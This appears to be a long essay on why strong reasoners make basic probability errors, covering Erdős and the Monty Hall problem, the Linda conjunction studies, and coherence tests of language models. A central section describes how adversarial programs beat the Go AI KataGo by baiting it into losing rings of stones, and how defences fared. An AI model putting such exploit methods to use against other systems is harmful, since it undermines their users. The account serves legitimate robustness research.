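Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, was an expert on probability. His friend from Budapest, Vazsonyi (1999), recalls telling him about the Monty Hall problem in 1995. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vazsonyi said the contestant should switch. Erdős replied that this was impossible and that switching should make no difference.

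The contestant's first choice is right one time in three. The host can reveal a goat whether or not it is right, so seeing one doesn't change that figure, and the car is behind the remaining door two times in three. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the others, and we can assume that he picks door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he never opens it. So

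P(car behind 2, given that the host opens 3) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/3.

Erdős's answer would be right if the host opened another door at random and happened to reveal a goat. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Monty Hall problem* stresses that the probabilities don't depend only on there being two closed doors, and that the contestant must know the host will certainly show a goat. Vazsonyi's printed wording doesn't say that the host *always* does this, so Erdős could have reasonably objected to it, but in Vazsonyi's account he never did.

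Vazsonyi drew a decision tree, but it didn't persuade Erdős. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded the reason for switching. Vazsonyi then showed him a computer simulation of 100,000 games, in which a contestant who didn't switch lost about two times in three. Erdős was reluctantly convinced, but said he still didn't understand why. In both this account and Vazsonyi's *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, he was satisfied only when the mathematician Ron Graham explained it to him a few days later.

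The story rests on one friend's memory, but it is plausible. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer, she received many complaints and printed letters from nine people with PhDs who told her she was wrong. Vazsonyi also thought at first that switching makes no difference. He believed people needed better methods rather than greater intelligence, since any student in his undergraduate course could solve the problem with a decision tree.

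Unlike d'Alembert, Erdős gave up his answer when he saw the results. People retell both stories because they are surprising, so neither shows how often able people make such mistakes.

### Linda, the doctors and the dice

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, measured how common one such mistake is. They described a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller *and* active in the feminist movement.

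Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". So did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken statistics courses, and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge probability by how well Linda resembles a typical bank teller or feminist bank teller. When they asked other students to rank the statements by resemblance, 85% put feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last.

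They then tried to make the conflict harder to miss.

| Version of the problem | Participants | Favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
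| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Knowing the subject matter didn't protect people either. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising doctors about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a conjunction like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read "partial paralysis", 60 said they hadn't taken it to mean that the patient had no other symptoms. When the researchers showed another group of doctors that they had made the same mistake, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

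Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Participants chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green to the start of that sequence, so the longer sequence could never appear without the shorter one. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, probably because its share of greens is closer to the die's. They made the same kind of choice as the forecaster who swaps a ticket on A for a ticket on "A and B".

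### What participants think the question means

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed that these answers are errors. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that "probable" has several meanings in everyday speech, including "plausible" and "credible". People also expect a speaker to tell them only what is relevant. The conjunction rule holds whatever Linda is like, so her description is irrelevant if the question is about mathematical probability. Participants may reasonably conclude that the researcher is asking something else.

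To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another study, they first asked students how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose. Of these students, 59% then ranked the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, compared with 88% of students who hadn't answered the typicality question. When they asked for numbers of women instead of probabilities, none of 20 students made the error.

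Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect themselves. They asked undergraduates what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of students. The share of students making this error fell to 25% when they were asked how many men out of 100 instead, and to 11% when they were also asked how many of the 100 were over 55. But Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people helped by making it easier to see that one group contains the other, not by clarifying a word.

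The meaning of "probable" seems to explain a good part of the Linda result. It can't explain the errors on the dice question, which didn't use the word, or on the heart attack question, which asked for percentages. Researchers also dispute how people read "and", which can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a joint study by opponents with Mellers as arbiter. Some students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and others estimated how many were bank tellers and feminists.

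The results depended on the rest of the questionnaire. When there were no other categories, students gave average estimates of 21 for "bank tellers", 30 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 22 for the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". This supported Hertwig. When students also had to rank five other categories, the estimates were 14, 26 and 23. This supported Kahneman, who thought that comparing categories encourages people to judge by resemblance. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end.

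Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people online and no other categories. On average, participants estimated that 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and gave 19 or 20 for the conjunction, whichever way it was phrased. This is evidence that the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect. But the effect depends on the story, because it appeared for Linda and not for a second character, James. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were Republican artists, which is coherent.

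No participant in these last two studies estimated both "bank tellers" and the conjunction, so none broke the conjunction rule outright. They are like an agent that has judged theorem A without hearing about the lemma. The averages show that people's estimates would tend to conflict if they gave both without comparing them.

Paying people for correct answers helps a little. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that 55% answered correctly when paid for right answers, compared with 45% otherwise. Some people make the mistake even when they are given the numbers. Suppose one player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which 2 of the 10 chips are blue. A team of two wins only if one member draws blue from a similar bag and the other draws blue from a bag in which 8 of the 10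 are blue. The single player has a 20% chance of winning, and the team has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8). Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite an experiment in which 29% of adults backed the team. In their own three studies, adults who made more errors about chips also tended to make more errors about people like Linda. This would be surprising if the Linda errors were only misunderstandings, although careless participants might do badly at both.

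Gigerenzer argues more broadly for *ecological rationality*, the idea that a mental shortcut is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. Judging by resemblance usually works. For example, a person in a police uniform is usually a police officer. Tversky and Kahneman deliberately wrote Linda's description so that the less probable answer would resemble her more. A mind that does well in ordinary life and badly on trick questions isn't obviously defective, and the Legg–Hutter measure also scores an agent by its results across environments.

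This shortcut also fails outside trick questions. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Planners who rely on detailed scenarios could easily make the same mistake when the stakes are much higher.

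### Whether intelligence protects people

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West report seven studies in which many well-known biases, including the conjunction effect, were uncorrelated with scores on tests of cognitive ability. But they found that more able people are better at avoiding some errors, such as *probability matching*. If 70% of the cards in a pack are red, someone who probability matches will guess red 70% of the time and be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Always guessing red would be right in 70%.

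Research on base rates shows the same split. Stanovich and West's 2008 studies found base-rate neglect uncorrelated with ability, but *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998), which reports two experiments with over 900 participants, found higher cognitive ability in people who had a related skill. They recognised that it matters how often the evidence would appear if the hypothesis were *false*, and they adjusted their probabilities correctly. In the medical test example, that frequency is the 5% false alarm rate.

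Whether able people avoid these errors depends largely on whether the problem gives them a reason to stop and calculate. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* says that conjunction effects and base-rate neglect are quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. Someone who sees only "bank tellers and feminists" has no second figure to compare with their own, however clever they are. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman found that training in statistics made almost no difference when the two key statements were in a list of eight, but trained students who rated only those two made the error much less often.

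These figures can also be used to estimate how strongly an error counts as evidence about the person who makes it. On the list of eight statements, 85% of the decision science students and 89% of the untrained undergraduates made the mistake. Seeing someone make it therefore multiplies the odds that they are a decision science student rather than an untrained undergraduate by 85/89, or about 0.96, which is hardly any evidence. With only two statements to rate, 36% of trained graduate students and 82% of undergraduates made the mistake, so seeing it cuts the odds that the person is in the trained group by more than half. This is only a rough guide, because the groups differed in more than their training, but it suggests that an agent's errors are better evidence of its ability when it makes them with both probabilities in view.

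Stanovich concludes that intelligence and rationality are separate traits. Intelligence tests measure how well people reason when someone tells them to. Rationality also requires them to notice when they need to reason, and to be willing to do it. On this view, a person could be brilliant and still trust a first impression that they could easily have checked, and the coin machine would be an extreme example of this.

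Critics reply that tests of rationality largely measure intelligence. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that rationality might appear to be part of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Rationality tests usually consist of unfamiliar problems, and scores on them correlate with scores on intelligence tests. Many of Stanovich's participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which tends to make correlations look weaker. The criticism is strong for puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, but weaker for *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, which Stanovich and West found to be virtually independent of intelligence.

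Intelligence may change people's first impressions as well as their ability to correct them. In experiments by Thompson et al. (2018), statistical information interfered with able reasoners when they tried to judge by their beliefs about people. The reverse was true of less able reasoners, whose beliefs interfered more with their statistical judgements. If this trend continued far beyond the human range, the right probability might be the first answer to occur to a superintelligence, but nobody has evidence about reasoners that capable.

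### Judging from a few mental samples

A sensible method can still produce incoherent answers if it has too little data. In 2020 the psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed the *Bayesian sampler*, a model of human judgement in which the mind imagines or remembers a few cases and counts how many fit, instead of storing probabilities. With so few cases, the share that fit is often extreme. If an event has a 10% chance, four random samples will contain no example of it about 66% of the time, so it would be rash to conclude from their absence that the event can't happen.

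The model therefore pulls each estimate towards one half. If *k* of *N* samples fit, one version of the rule gives

estimate = (k + 1) / (N + 2).

So an event that appears in none of four samples gets an estimate of 1/6, or 17%, instead of 0%. Someone who initially thinks that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely would get the same estimate by using Bayes' rule. If that assumption is right, the adjustment reduces the average squared error for four samples by a third, from 1/24 to 1/36.

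The adjustment also creates conjunction errors. Suppose that, in the mind's full store of cases, 10% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 8% are feminist bank tellers, which is coherent. Because a conjunction takes more effort to imagine, the mind might use ten samples for bank tellers and only four for feminist bank tellers. Its average estimates would then be (1 + 1)/12, or 17%, for bank tellers and (0.32 + 1)/6, or 22%, for feminist bank tellers, because the adjustment pulls an estimate from a smaller sample further towards one half. In a single pair of judgements, the conjunction gets the higher estimate about 52% of the time.

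These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that coherent knowledge and a reasonable rule can lead to incoherent answers. Zhu and colleagues describe this as giving up some coherence for better accuracy. Their model makes the same average predictions for conjunctions as an earlier one that attributes the errors to random noise, but it did better in an experiment on conditional probabilities. It is a less convincing account of people who see the two statements about Linda side by side and defend the wrong choice. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 58 students to compare two arguments, 65% preferred the one based on resemblance over a plain explanation of why every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and more samples wouldn't have helped them.

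### From human minds to other agents

Any agent that answers questions one at a time, by a quick method that doesn't compare the answers, can make conjunction errors, even if it is intelligent and knows some probability. The decision science students knew the rule but didn't apply it to the list of eight statements, which suggests that learning a rule doesn't by itself change the quick method. D'Alembert and Erdős show that being good at related work isn't enough to prevent basic probability errors either.

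Having too few samples is a more human problem. If a machine took 10,000 samples for "bank teller" and 4,000 for the conjunction, the adjustment would hardly matter, and the machine would rate the conjunction as more probable less than once in ten thousand times. The tendencies to be swayed by a good story and to guess what a questioner means also come from human life, so there is no reason to expect them in every intelligent agent. But a system that learned from human writing might pick them up, and language models show some similar patterns.

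Bostrom's standard compares a machine with people, so human errors also affect how high it is. A machine that ranked the conjunction higher in only 20% of problems like Linda's would do far better than the decision science students did, but worse than the same students would with a pencil and a reminder of the conjunction rule. Whether the machine greatly exceeds human performance at judging chances therefore depends on which of these performances we compare it with.

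## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

D'Alembert and Erdős made elementary mistakes about chance despite being first-rate mathematicians. Similarly, programs that play the board game Go are far stronger than any human player but make some mistakes that a beginner can see.

### How KataGo estimates its chances

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

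KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. A search then refines these figures by following promising lines of play, applying the network to each new position and averaging the results. This lowers the estimate for a move that looks good but soon leads to trouble. Each step of the search counts as one *visit*. KataGo played more than 50 million games against itself in training, which adjusted the network to predict who would win.

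KataGo's estimated chance of losing is 100% minus its estimated chance of winning, so the two estimates can't break the complement rule. But they can be badly calibrated, for example if KataGo loses most of the games in which it estimates a 99% chance of winning.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began by playing random moves against early versions of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it started to win. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

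The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. In a sample of 250 games, its estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three. On the logarithmic score, those forecasts were at least 5.2 nats a game worse than a correct forecast of 1.2%, or about 250 times the coin machine's loss on each bad forecast. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost every game.

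The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game they analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

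KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary when using 4,096 visits per move, although Wang and colleagues estimate that it needs only a few hundred to outplay every human. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

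The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary loses to amateurs. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

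### From 99% to defeat

In the games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

A sound forecast of 99% should rarely collapse like this. If a coherent agent expects to learn by Bayes' rule, its present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. Suppose a 99% forecast has a probability *q* of falling to 1% before the game ends. Even if it rises to 100% in every other case, the average is 0.01*q* + (1 − *q*), which is at least 0.99 only if *q* is no more than 1/99. Such a collapse should therefore happen in at most about one game in 99, but it usually happened against this adversary.

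KataGo's training may explain the mistake. It learned its estimates by playing against itself, so its opponent misjudged rings in the same way and rarely exploited the error. An estimate of 99% might be reasonable against a copy of KataGo but very wrong against an opponent that sets the trap.

The estimates also depended on details that should hardly have mattered. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in a position so that the ring was no longer closed. The best move and the groups in danger stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo gave very different estimates.

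It is less clear that this is a *basic* error, meaning one the agent could find and correct with little computation. A person can see the danger almost immediately, but KataGo's method failed even with a billion visits. How easily an agent can correct an error depends on how it thinks as well as how much computing power it has.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it beat the improved KataGo in 47% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

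Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its assessment from small areas of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant areas more directly. Each result below is for an adversary trained against the program it played.

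| Program | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries captured rings. Training the ones that beat KataGo took at most 26% as much computing as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't legally recapture. An adversary that exploited it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

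Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for some large groups. The transformer's losses show that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause.

The defences did help. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. But the arms race seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 version beat the final one in 66% of games.

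These results count against the argument that optimisation removes errors that people can predict. KataGo lost games because of the error, its developer knew about the problem, and by May 2024 the program had trained against it for well over a year. Training removed particular versions of the error much faster than it removed the general weakness. But the newest network tested is from May 2024, so the experiments don't show how well the current KataGo would do.

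### Average and worst-case performance

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. He won the deciding game by protecting territory. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had said before the match that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine, by contrast, could give an earlier KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win.

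The weakness barely affects measures of average performance. Go players use Elo ratings, under which a player rated *d* points below an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. The human should therefore win about one game in 44. If KataGo also lost one game in 10,000 by misjudging a ring, its rating would fall by less than one point. The Legg–Hutter measure would hardly change either, because an environment containing an opponent that can set this trap probably needs a long program and so has very little weight.

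A worst-case standard leads to the opposite conclusion. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if nobody could substantially and reliably improve its results by handing certain decisions to a person of ordinary skill. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight. All the programs they tested fail, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring almost every time. KataGo also fails the efficiency test, because people can predict the mistake and see a better move.

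Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, now prefers "typically superhuman". A blog post about the attack goes further in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Bostrom's definition fits Wu's description better than the blog's because it compares cognitive performance across a domain. A player that beats every champion in ordinary games greatly exceeds human performance at Go, even if it has an exploitable weakness.

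A worst-case standard needs a rule for which opponents count, much as an average needs a weight for each environment. Tseng and colleagues imagine an almost all-powerful opponent that beats the program but resigns as soon as a human takes over a move. No program could be human-robust against such an opponent.

The ring mistake is also poor evidence that a player is weak. A competent human would normally save the ring, but people have used the attack to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. If an otherwise strong player on a Go server makes the mistake, an observer should become *more* confident that it is a program stronger than any human, because the mistake is typical of programs and most of those programs are very good.

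### Rare positions, human blind spots and narrow programs

These rings seem to occur very rarely in normal play. KataGo came out in 2019 and is widely used by professionals and enthusiasts, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. This rarity is a good reason to trust KataGo's analysis of an ordinary game. It doesn't justify trusting KataGo against an opponent who has read about the attack, because that opponent has a reason to create the rings.

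People have exploitable weaknesses too, and nobody has tested them as harshly. The adversary trained on about a million games, mostly against copies of KataGo that couldn't learn from their losses. Nobody can train against copies of Shin Jin-seo. Shin was vulnerable to surprise even in an ordinary match against KataGo. In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that, he said, it made a month of preparation useless. The move may have lost KataGo about a point, but Shin lost the game. In the third game, KataGo tried another unfamiliar opening, and he responded calmly and won.

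Comparing a program's worst case with a person's average is therefore an unfair way to conclude that the person is more intelligent. The comparison still helps in deciding how much to rely on the program, because a person who loses to a trick will usually look out for it next time, while a program that is no longer being trained, and every copy of it, can keep losing to the same trick indefinitely.

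KataGo only plays Go, which is a more serious limit on the lesson. It can't read a description of the attack, reflect on why its estimate collapsed, or write a program to check its rings. A general agent might do all three. KataGo's failure to correct itself is therefore weak evidence that a general superintelligence would keep making an error after someone explained it.

The Go case is stronger evidence that great ability doesn't remove errors nobody has found yet. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that some people had expected sufficiently capable systems to be immune to this kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues argue that this immunity should have been easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only a limited set of legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Systems that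 deal with the open world give attackers many more options.

The problem also occurs in Nim, a matchstick game with a known rule for perfect play. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes an experiment in which programs that learned Nim by self-play did well on small boards. On larger boards, they missed winning moves despite heavy training, and their predictions became close to random. A general agent could avoid these mistakes by looking up the rule, but only if it suspected that its own judgement needed checking.

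## Frontier language models asked for probabilities

Unlike KataGo, which can't read a description of its mistakes, language models learn from text that includes many explanations of the standard probability errors. The best AI systems are now extremely capable. In October 2026, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into a hardened simulated company network with no active defenders in every completed run. Researchers have mostly tested the coherence of other, publicly available models, so their results may not apply to the Astra models or to whatever system produced the proof.

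### One probability by two routes

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether a model gives the same probability when it can reach it in two ways. The *law of total probability* says that the chance of an event X is the average of its chances in each possible circumstance z, weighted by how likely each circumstance is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

For each item, Potash gave a model some records and asked for P(X), each P(z) and each P(X given z) in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. Potash then compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the sum, over every z, of its answers for P(z) times P(X given z). If the two differ, the model's answers are incoherent, even if one of them is exactly right.

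One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three sources have reported on it. Careful sources, which make up 65% of all sources, are right 85% of the time, and careless ones are right 55% of the time. The first source has no track record and says the plant will stay open. The second, a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette, says the same. The third, whose five past reports were all correct, says the plant will close. The hidden circumstance is whether the Gazette is careful.

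Without a track record, the first source is right with a probability of 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.745. The third is very likely to be careful, which makes it right with a probability of about 0.833. The odds of closure start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The first source's report multiplies them by 0.255/0.745 and the third's by 0.833/0.167, which brings them to about 0.73. If the Gazette is careful, its report multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85, and the chance of closure is 11.4%. If it is careless, the multiplier is 0.45/0.55 and the chance is 37.4%. Given its record and its latest report, the Gazette is only 25.8% likely to be careful, so

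P(closure) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

These are the correct values, not a model's answers. Suppose a model gave the same figures for the Gazette and for the two conditional chances, but said the chance of closure was 40% when asked directly. Potash measures such gaps in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds are −0.405 for 40% and −0.814 for 30.7%, so the gap would be about 0.41. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

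Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash also asked some items in three wordings, to separate answers that vary with the wording from conflicts that persist regardless of it.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent conflict detected | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | Yes, but small | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | No | 500 |
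| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | Yes | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens (words and word fragments) while working towards an answer. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared each model with itself across the three wordings of the same item. Answers were neither more nor less coherent when the wording drew out more reasoning.

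The samples are small, with 90 items for the average gaps and 57 for the persistent conflict test. Potash's data don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differ in average gap. "No" in the table means only that the data are compatible with zero persistent conflict. For Opus, they are also compatible with a persistent conflict larger than GPT's. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Grok on low and GLM and DeepSeek on high.

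### Where the conflicts arise

When a synthetic item stated every number and left only the calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Gaps were larger when the records used words like "usually" instead of numbers, and largest when X was a claim with several linked parts that all had to be true. When the records for these claims used words, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

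When asked directly about a claim with several parts, Haiku tended to give a higher probability than the sum built from its other answers. It may have overrated the whole claim relative to its parts, which would resemble the conjunction fallacy. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than the sums. Most of the persistent conflict varied in size and direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it.

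One of the rare failures on a fully specified item is easy to follow. The records cover 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question is how likely a battery is to keep more than 80% of its capacity if someone charges it slowly, *whichever* line it came from. Technicians had charged 139 batteries from the older line slowly, and 110 of them kept their capacity. They had done the same with 57 from the newer line, and 22 kept theirs. The older line made 54% of all the batteries, so the answer is

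0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57 ≈ 0.605.

DeepSeek gave every part of this sum correctly in its separate answers, but its direct answer was 0.6735, which is 132/196, the proportion of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. Most of those batteries came from the older line, whose slowly charged batteries did better, so the figure is too high for a battery picked at random. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging on the same item. These are basic errors, because both models had all the data and arithmetic they needed, but both answered the matching question about the other kind of charging correctly.

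A large gap between the direct answer and the sum is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong, but you can't tell which one from the gap alone. When the two answers conflicted badly, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

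### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used Dutch books to test language models. They gave the last 60 daily returns of a share to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events the next day. They asked each question in a separate conversation. A program then found the bets at those probabilities that would guarantee the largest profit.

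In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. With tickets priced at these probabilities, a bettor could buy a third of a $1 ticket on each move and sell a third of a ticket on either happening. The payouts cancel, leaving a certain profit of a third of the 3.3-cent difference, or about 1.1 cents.

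The guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence, so making a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95% of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, so its conflicts weren't mainly random. They depended much more on how the questions were asked. They almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions together, and they usually grew when the prompt included an irrelevant note, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes saying that the person asking felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of about 70%, but even a remark that their phone battery was at 70% made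 the forecasts less coherent. Being swayed in this way is hardly strange intelligence in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, because irrelevant numbers also sway people's estimates.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also reports that models often broke the rules of probability when their answers came from different conversations, but that the stronger ones were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. As with the Linda problem, conflicts between separate answers are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than conflicts between figures visible at the same time, but they can still harm someone who combines forecasts from many conversations.

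### How much has changed since 2023

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing a model's forecasts against one another, because nobody yet knows which forecasts are right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed such tests. For instance, they sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve.

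Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player. In positions without pawns or castling, turning the board doesn't change who is winning, yet Leela's evaluation changed noticeably in about 6% of such positions, and very occasionally by an enormous amount. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

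Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events. They combined the answers into formulas that must equal zero if the answers are coherent, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

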